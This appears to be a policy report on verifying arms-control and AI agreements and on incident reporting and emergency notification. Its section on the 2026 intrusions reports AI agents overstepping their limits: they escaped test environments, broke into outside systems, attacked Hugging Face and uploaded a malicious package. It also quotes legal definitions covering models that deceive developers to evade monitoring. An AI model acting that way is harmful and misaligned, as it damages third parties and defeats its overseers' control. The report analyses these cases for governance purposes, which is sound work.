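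The inspections never resumed. Russia blocked them in 2022 amid the war in Ukraine and suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. New START expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace its inspections. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and they have a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The loss of inspections therefore matters most for detecting warheads added to existing missiles, which would expand an arsenal faster than building new missiles.

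### Why the biological weapons ban has no inspections

The BWC bans biological weapons completely but gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. When governments negotiated it in 1971, the Soviet Union opposed inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his government thought the weapons had little military value, so it was willing to accept a ban it couldn't check. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

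Counting material would not work for biological agents as it does for uranium. Bacteria multiply, so a tiny sample can become a large stock within days, and a state can destroy the stock just as quickly. The convention also permits work with dangerous organisms for vaccines, treatment and defence. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory must therefore judge what it is for.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it. In the 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

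### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked for an explanation in 1980. The Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten infected meat. Soviet doctors repeated this account in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible.

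President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then went to Sverdlovsk to investigate. They mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2. A plume of spores from the laboratory could explain this pattern, but contaminated meat could not. Two Russian pathologists had also secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

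Meselson's team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the accident. The methods were simple, and the researchers could probably have reached the same conclusion within months if the Soviet Union had let them in. Governments can therefore sometimes establish what happened in a biological accident without access to the laboratory, if they can interview people and examine medical evidence nearby.

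### Attempts to add verification

In 1992, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to one another's biological sites. The visits soon stopped amid disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

UN inspectors had more success in Iraq, where they had far greater powers. By early 1995, they had noticed that Iraq had imported much more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents for weapons, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law in August led to much fuller disclosures. The case weakens the claim that nobody can verify a ban on biological weapons, but few governments would accept the inspection terms that the UN imposed on Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War.

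From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits. It would also have let members request an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. The United States argued that the visits would probably not catch a determined cheat but could expose American defence work and companies' trade secrets.

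These objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's two requirements. Supporters of the protocol replied that even modest inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that negotiators had included protections for secrets. They also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit commercial chemical plants while the owners cover or remove sensitive items inspectors do not need to see. This precedent weakened the American objection about trade secrets. The objection about detection was stronger, because a biology laboratory is harder to judge than a chemical plant, since small amounts matter and the same work can serve defence or attack.

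The remaining tool is a confidence-building measure under which members have, since 1987, exchanged yearly declarations about high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. In recent years, between half and two-thirds of the nearly 190 members have filed one. Nobody is responsible for checking the declarations, and the Soviet Union filed them for years without mentioning its weapons programme.

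The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate suspected use of biological or chemical weapons. This mechanism dates from 1987 and does not cover secret development or production. *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026) reports that Russia, China and 16 other states asked in October 2026 for a review of the mechanism's rules, which have hardly changed since 1990. The rules probably need updating after so long, but Western governments have resisted earlier Russian attempts to reopen them because they feared the investigators would lose their independence.

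### The BWC working group in 2026

In December 2022, BWC members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes possible legally binding measures, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The group works by consensus and has seven topics, including confidence-building and verification as separate topics.

Progress has been slow. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group had five negotiating days left. Members had moved closer to agreement on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) reports that it was difficult to get members to formally approve what they had already agreed informally.

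The final session opened in Geneva on December 7. The draft recommendations included a path towards stronger compliance and verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if the group adopts its report, the convention's 2027 review conference must approve the recommendations. Members would still have to negotiate the inspections.

President Trump proposed a different approach at the UN in September 2025, saying the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. AI could plausibly search scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and reports of disease for signs of a secret programme. Much of this evidence would come from outside the laboratories, so states would have to reveal fewer secrets.

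False alarms would be a serious problem because violations are rare. Suppose the system examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which are breaking the rules. It detects 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 violators and about 100 innocent laboratories, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. The system could still help decide where to look, but someone would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do that.

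### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how inspections might work for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Developers and data centre owners would confidentially report what computers they had and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

- Did the developer train and run its models in the way it reported?
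- Do the models meet the agreed rules, such as passing a safety test?
- Did anyone use a known data centre for large projects that they didn't report?
- Does anyone have a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about?

A sensible cheater would choose violations that fall under the question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations under three of the questions but only 30% under the fourth, the whole system would catch only about 30% of that cheater's violations.

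Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent sources of evidence for each question. They identify six: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of revealing a violation and all six were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. In practice, they would not be fully independent, since a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

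The methods differ greatly in how ready they are.

| What to check | How | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Register each advanced chip at the factory and track where it goes | Feasible while few factories make them, but no international register exists |
| **Data centres** | Satellite images, electricity records, company documents, whistleblowers | Works for large sites |
| **Use of a known data centre** | Power sensors, records of network traffic, features inside chips | Designs and laboratory tests |
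| **A reported training run** | Repeat parts of it on computers that both sides trust | Technical problems remain |
| **Evaluation results** | Run the test on secure chips that release only the result | Small pilot projects |

Finding large data centres is the most advanced part of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. The threshold rests on a single study. The paper also cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for the biggest sites, so governments could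 probably find many more.

Working out what a data centre is doing is much harder. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a single chip in a laboratory, using a sensor on the power supply to learn the pattern of permitted work. The method then flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained undeclared training. This is a very good result, but it comes from one chip, and a data centre can have 100,000. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a power meter alone cannot distinguish training from other work with a similar pattern of power use. Inspectors would therefore need to combine sensors with other evidence, such as the record of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

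Features inside the chips could eventually give the most detailed evidence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the most useful for a treaty are the least developed. A built-in meter that counts a chip's calculations, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. An agreement that began sooner would have to rely mainly on satellites, chip records, whistleblowers and interviews. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

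Large data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s, since they take a long time to build and are hard to hide. The work inside them is more like aircraft production, because it can switch from permitted to forbidden without any visible change. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that states could agree on limits to the number or size of data centres much sooner than on rules for the work inside. But limits on size would also block much harmless work.

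### Cheaper training, copied models and trade secrets

Falling training costs make dangerous projects harder to find. Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold drop every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in four years if training takes the same time. A cluster of that size is well below what satellites can reliably find.

Baker and colleagues would focus on the most advanced models to give governments time to prepare, as would defenders of an IAEA for AI. States could gain more time by limiting chip production, but this would seriously hurt everyone who uses chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even if a dangerous project needed only a few chips, inspectors could still monitor the ones they had tracked from the factory. They could miss chips that someone acquired before tracking began.

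Copied models are a harder problem because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, but running one copy takes far fewer chips, and small-scale use is mostly outside what Baker and colleagues try to verify. They suggest that security features in chips might keep a model encrypted so that only approved chips could run it. This could help with models that companies keep to themselves, but not with models released for anyone to download. For those, the useful check is a safety test before release.

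Trade secrets raise the same difficulty as military bases did. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who could copy it would be a danger to its owner. Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors could test a model without seeing it, using a technique called confidential computing:

1. The developer and the inspectors examine the test program and agree on what it may reveal.
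2. The developer supplies the model, and the inspectors supply the test questions, both in encrypted form.
3. A secure chip runs the program and releases only the result, such as "pass" or "fail".
4. A digital signature shows that the result came from the agreed program.

Like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, this technique is meant to reveal one fact and keep the rest secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions, and each side would also have to trust whoever made the chips. The technique could already help a company that wants to cooperate with its own government, but it is not yet secure enough for the United States and China to trust it with their most valuable models.

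## What counts as a reportable incident, and why parties hide them

The staff of a company or laboratory usually know first when something goes wrong, because they are there every day and inspectors visit only occasionally. People elsewhere depend on them to report it. A reporting duty therefore needs to define clearly what to report and give the party at fault a reason to comply.

### Harm, incidents and near misses

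Harm is the damage itself, such as an infection or the loss of a company's files. Other terms describe what leads to harm or could lead to it.

| Term | Meaning | In a laboratory | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Something that could cause harm | A freezer holds a dangerous virus | An agent can break into computers |
| **Vulnerability** | A weakness that makes harm more likely | A safety cabinet has a worn seal | A test computer has an internet connection that nobody noticed |
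| **Near miss** | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The virus leaks, but a filter catches it | The agent gets online, but staff stop it in time |
| **Incident** | An event that caused harm | A worker catches the virus | The agent deletes another company's files |
| **Discovery of a dangerous capability** | Learning that a technology could do serious harm | An experiment makes a virus spread more easily | A test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon |

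A test that reveals a dangerous capability has worked as intended, but other developers may still need to know the result because their own models might soon have the same capability. A detailed report could also help someone misuse the discovery. Security researchers face the same problem with vulnerabilities, so they usually tell a product's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

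The most widely used definitions of AI incidents come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. The most severe category is an "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

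### Three purposes of disclosure

People disclose incidents for three different purposes, and each needs its own threshold, speed and audience.

| | Emergency notification | Confidential reporting | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Let people protect themselves | Let others learn from the failure | Let outsiders hold someone responsible |
| **Threshold** | Serious harm is under way or reasonably likely | Low, including near misses and vulnerabilities | Actual harm, or a serious failure of safeguards |
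| **Speed** | Hours | Days or weeks | Weeks or months, once the facts are clear |
| **Audience** | Those in danger and those who can help | Other developers or laboratories | Everyone |

Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers. The hospital needs to know within hours which machines to disconnect, even if nobody yet understands how the agent got in. Other developers need the technical cause so they can check for the same weakness. The public needs to know whether the developer was careless and what it has changed since, but does not need instructions for repeating the attack.

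Emergency warnings should go out before an attack is certain. If warning a hospital of a real attack prevents 50 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. The threshold should be somewhat higher in practice, because people start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

A single reporting channel would serve these purposes badly. Staff would have good reason to keep quiet about near misses if every report became public, but under complete secrecy a company could report the same failure every year without its customers finding out.

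### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators rate the severity of events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from level 0, for events with no safety significance, to level 7, for major accidents. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

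Officials judge an event in three ways, and the highest result becomes its rating:

- **People and the environment.** They estimate how much radiation escaped and how much people received. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both reached level 7.
- **Barriers and control.** They look at damage inside the plant. Three Mile Island in 1979 rates a 5 because much of the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped.
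- **Defence in depth.** They ask how many safeguards failed and how many remained. In 1989, a fire at Vandellós in Spain damaged several safety systems but released no radiation. It rates a 3, the highest level for a near miss.

INES helps the public understand an event, but it is a poor trigger for emergency warnings because ratings can take weeks to settle. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 only after a month. The scale also stops at 7, so Fukushima and Chernobyl have the same rating, even though Japanese officials estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation.

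An AI scale could use the same three kinds of judgement. For harm, it could add a level for each tenfold increase in financial damage. If level 4 started at $1 million, level 7 would start at $1 billion. Deaths and injuries would need a similar scale of their own.

Officials could assess control by asking how many outside systems an AI entered, how long it acted before anyone noticed and whether staff could stop it. They could assess defence in depth by counting the safeguards between the event and serious harm. An agent that gets online but still faces a second barrier is less worrying than one that fails to cause harm only by luck.

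AI incidents are hard to rate on a severity scale, mainly because AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose. Experts would have to decide how a stolen medical database compares with a day without electricity, and they might disagree by more than one level. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a similar problem in European law, where authorities may judge the threshold for a "serious" incident differently. A scale would still be useful for control and defence in depth, since investigators can check most of the facts in those areas.

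### What AI developers must report

Incident reports are necessary even when a model has been tested before release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that some abilities may emerge only after release, and that a general-purpose model can cause many kinds of harm because it has so many uses. Lawmakers have responded with several reporting rules, which differ in what triggers a report and how long the developer then has to file it.

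| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD framework** | An incident or hazard | None; voluntary | Any authority or database that adopts it |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office |
| **EU Code of Practice** | A known or reasonably suspected serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office |
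| **California, SB 53** | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 1, 2027) | A finding or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 1, 2027) | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and attorney general |

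The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common form for reports. It has 29 questions, chosen from 88 in four existing systems. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The developer's name and the country where the incident happened are optional. Leaving them optional makes it easier for outsiders to file a report, but a government would need both to warn another country. The framework allows authorities to make more questions mandatory, and an agreement between states should do so for these two.

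Article 73 of the AI Act, one of two tracks in the European rules, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the deadlines for reporting a serious incident as 15 days in general, 10 if someone may have died, and two for some of the most serious or widespread cases. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) notes that the Act does not define "incident" on its own or require reports of less serious incidents.

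This track may not have much effect for some time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receiving serious incident reports about them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

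The Act's other track, which matters more for frontier AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet that duty. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). They then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

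The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. But a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission gained the power to enforce those requirements on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

**The three American states** share one definition. In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" means any of four things:

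1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
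3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word but set stricter reporting deadlines. New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but legislators got it shortened to 72 hours and secured a "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

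The change of trigger may matter as much as the shorter deadline. A company that has to report only what it has discovered can delay reporting by investigating slowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also start when the company learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this is a weak form of emergency notification, because it covers only risks from a critical safety incident, and three of the four types of incident require that harm has already happened. If an agent escaped and seemed likely to hurt people but had not yet done so, the rule would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

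None of these definitions clearly covers the discovery of a dangerous capability. The three states partly address this with a separate requirement that large developers submit summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from four American companies got into real outside systems, mostly during tests. In the best-known case, escaped OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The public learned from Australia's prime minister about a separate intrusion into the country's health statistics.

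Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude.

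Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The OECD definitions cover all of these cases. They include harm during development, so they apply even though the models were still in testing. Financial and reputational damage to a company counts as harm to property, so a break-in is an incident if the victim lost money or customers, or had to pay for repairs. A break-in that caused no harm was still a hazard, because it could plausibly have caused some.

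Fewer cases would be serious incidents under European rules. The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest candidate, and the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to apply. The attack happened after the duty to report began but before the Commission could enforce the rules. Whether the other cases qualify depends on how much damage the models did and whether the rules covered those models at the time. Disruption of infrastructure must generally be serious and irreversible to count, so an intrusion that closed a hospital for two days might not qualify under that heading.

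Based on public information, the American definition probably covers none of them. No deaths or injuries have been reported, which rules out the first and third types. The damage was far below $1 billion, which probably rules out the second, although a lawyer could argue that an autonomous cyberattack is a catastrophic risk materialising on a small scale. The fourth type requires a model to deceive its developer, and Anthropic found no concealment. OpenAI's case comes closest to qualifying, because its agents did get past the company's controls. It would count if they did so by deception and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

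This is a serious gap in the state laws, because these were the clearest warnings yet that developers can lose control of their models. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped, since a 72-hour deadline applies only to reportable events. A better definition would cover any case in which a frontier model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. Regulators would get more reports, but they could handle minor cases with a short form.

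The state laws also do not expressly require a developer to warn the owner of the system or a foreign government. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other countries. New York's lets officials share them with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's government. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still require a company to notify victims.

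### The decision to report

Even a well-written reporting duty fails if companies lose less by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose a company that reports an incident suffers a loss of *R*, which includes forgone business, legal trouble and embarrassment. If the company conceals the incident, someone exposes it with probability *q*. The company then suffers *R* anyway, plus an extra loss of *P* for the cover-up. Its expected loss from concealment is *q*(*R* + *P*), so a company that cares only about these losses reports the incident if *R* is less than *q*(*R* + *P*).

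Suppose *R* = 10 and *P* = 5. With a 50% chance of exposure, the company would lose 7.5 on average by hiding the incident and 10 by reporting it, so it hides the incident. With an 80% chance, it would lose 12 on average by hiding the incident, so it reports it. The break-even probability is *R*/(*R* + *P*), or about 67% here.

The three ways to encourage reporting are to make it cheaper, make exposure more likely and punish concealment more. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the costs. A lower figure means a company will report even when it has a good chance of escaping detection.

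| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost if exposed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Incidents cost less, whether reported or exposed | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Only companies that report pay less | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| The penalty for concealment triples | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| The punishment for incidents themselves doubles | 20 | 25 | 80% |

The last row complicates the case for punishing careless companies, because harsher punishment gives companies a reason to hide incidents as well as to prevent them. Leniency for those that report weakens the reason to prevent incidents, since a careless company could escape with little punishment by confessing. A reasonable compromise is to waive fines for near misses that companies report promptly, while still making them compensate anyone they harm.

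**Legal protection for reporting.** California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky but also keeps information from the public. The states will publish only combined, anonymous summaries, and California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Airlines and other industries have separate systems for confidentially sharing information about failures.

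Harsher penalties for concealment would give companies more reason to report incidents. Illinois fines companies at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and BillTrack50 lists the same amounts for New York. These fines are tiny for the companies concerned. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million, and being caught hiding it would cost the same plus a $1 million fine. Reporting would then save the company money only if the chance of exposure were above 91%. Europe's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which would lower that threshold to about 3%.

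Lost trust can add much more to *P* than an American fine does, especially for a company whose customers depend on its honesty. Illinois fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine for ignoring it. If *P* is zero, the break-even probability is 100%, so a company that cared only about these losses would never gain by reporting.

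The 2026 intrusions left traces in other people's computers, so the developers could not count on keeping them secret. This may help explain why several became public within a few months. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to notice, so the public record probably misses many such cases. A company with more disclosed incidents is not necessarily less safe, because it may look harder for them or be more honest about them.

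Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure even when an incident has no outside victim. If each person who knows about an incident has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 40% with 10 people and 79% with 30. A company can lower that chance by telling fewer people, but this leaves fewer people to fix the problem. Illinois's act forbids retaliation against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and the state's general whistleblower law can protect others.

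Governments face the same choice, but nobody can easily fine them. Officials may also care less about exposure if they expect it to come after they leave office. If an official counts future losses at half their value, the expected loss from concealment with an 80% chance of exposure falls from 12 to 6, and hiding the incident becomes the better choice for the official again. The Soviet account of the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak lasted 13 years, longer than the leaders at the time stayed in power. Agreements between governments therefore have to rely more on making warnings easier to give, for example by letting a state describe the danger to others without first admitting fault.

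## Emergency warnings between governments

An emergency notification between governments is a fast warning from the state where something has gone wrong to the states it may harm. It depends on three separate arrangements that people often confuse when discussing AI.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline** | A quick way to talk | The US-Soviet line of 1963 | Whether anyone has to use it |
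| **Duty to notify** | A rule about when to warn and what to include | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | What the other side does with the warning |
| **Joint response plan** | Agreed roles once a warning arrives | The Canada-US plan for oil spills | Whether people and equipment are ready |

A government can have a hotline and never call, or owe a warning and have no working number to ring.

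### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26, 1986. The plant's managers sent Moscow misleadingly low radiation readings at first, but by that evening a government commission at the site knew the accident was very serious. On Sunday afternoon, the authorities evacuated about 49,000 people from the nearby town of Pripyat. They still had not told any other country about the accident, although the wind was carrying radioactive material towards Poland and Scandinavia.

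At about 7 a.m. on Monday, 28 April 1986, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The staff suspected a leak at their own plant until other Swedish stations reported similar readings. Scientists then used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked about it, Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. At about 9 p.m. in Moscow, almost 68 hours after the explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor there. The newsreader did not say when it had happened or how much radiation had escaped.

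The delay mattered most to neighbouring countries. Poland's own monitors detected the cloud early on Monday, and on Tuesday evening the government began handing out iodine, which stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. More than 10 million Polish children received it within days, but iodine works best when people take it shortly before exposure or within a few hours afterwards. A Soviet warning on Saturday would have let Poland start before the cloud arrived.

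### The convention of 1986

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect a month later and now has more than 120 parties.

The duty to warn begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border or may cross one in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. Nobody has to have suffered harm. The rule covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioactive sources, including those on satellites. The state where the accident happened must then do three things:

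1. **Warn at once.** It tells the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where.
2. **Send details promptly.** These include the likely cause, the type and amount of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect people.
3. **Keep in touch.** It updates the information and answers questions from affected states as far as it reasonably can.

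Each party also names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock. A state can send the first message before it knows the cause, so it can warn others without admitting fault. On the same day, states adopted a second convention, on assistance after a nuclear accident, which covers requests for experts and equipment.

The convention's main omission is accidents involving nuclear weapons. The danger was already familiar, because an American bomber had broken up over Palomares in Spain in 1966 and scattered plutonium on farmland. But the nuclear powers did not want a legal duty to discuss their weapons. Under the convention, states "may" give notice of accidents outside its scope but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers separately promised to do so for weapons accidents.

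The convention also has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and the state that had the accident judges for itself whether the release matters to other states.

### The ruthenium cloud and Fukushima

In late September and early October 2017, monitors in most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No state declared an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) collected measurements from across the continent and concluded that the release probably came from the southern Urals in Russia. The material was about two years old and unusually pure, which pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel, such as Russia's Mayak complex in the same region. Russia denied an accident at Mayak and suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere.

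The evidence for a Russian source is strong, but it does not prove that Russia broke the convention. The levels that reached other European countries were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad. Russia probably still had a duty to notify, because nobody could have been sure at the start how far such a large release would spread or how diluted it would be. No outside body had the power to visit Mayak and settle the question. If the convention had set a lower threshold for a short, routine message, Russia could not have used the lack of safety significance abroad as an excuse.

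Japan contacted the IAEA about the Fukushima accident within hours of the earthquake on March 11, 2011, and sent frequent updates, but other governments still struggled to judge the danger. On March 16, the United States advised Americans within about 80 km of the plant to leave, while Japan had ordered people to evacuate only within 20 km. The IAEA could pass on what Japan reported, but states did not give it the job of publishing its own forecasts until that September.

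In April, the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea objected that it had not been properly warned. Japan later acknowledged that it had given neighbouring countries inadequate notice. Notification was much better after Fukushima than after Chernobyl, but Fukushima shows that a government can report promptly to an international agency and still fail to inform its neighbours.

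### Crisis contacts between nuclear powers

Nuclear powers also need to warn each other about events that might look like an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

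The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

The 1963 agreement did not say when either side had to call. An agreement of September 1971 added duties. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other immediately in two situations, if they created a risk of nuclear war:

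- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon.
- A missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or signs of interference.

The two governments also promised to announce some missile launches in advance, and each could ask the other about an unexplained nuclear incident. The duty to warn depends on the risk that the other side will misunderstand an incident, so it can apply even if no radiation crosses a border. Little public evidence shows how often either government used the accident clause, so its value is hard to measure.

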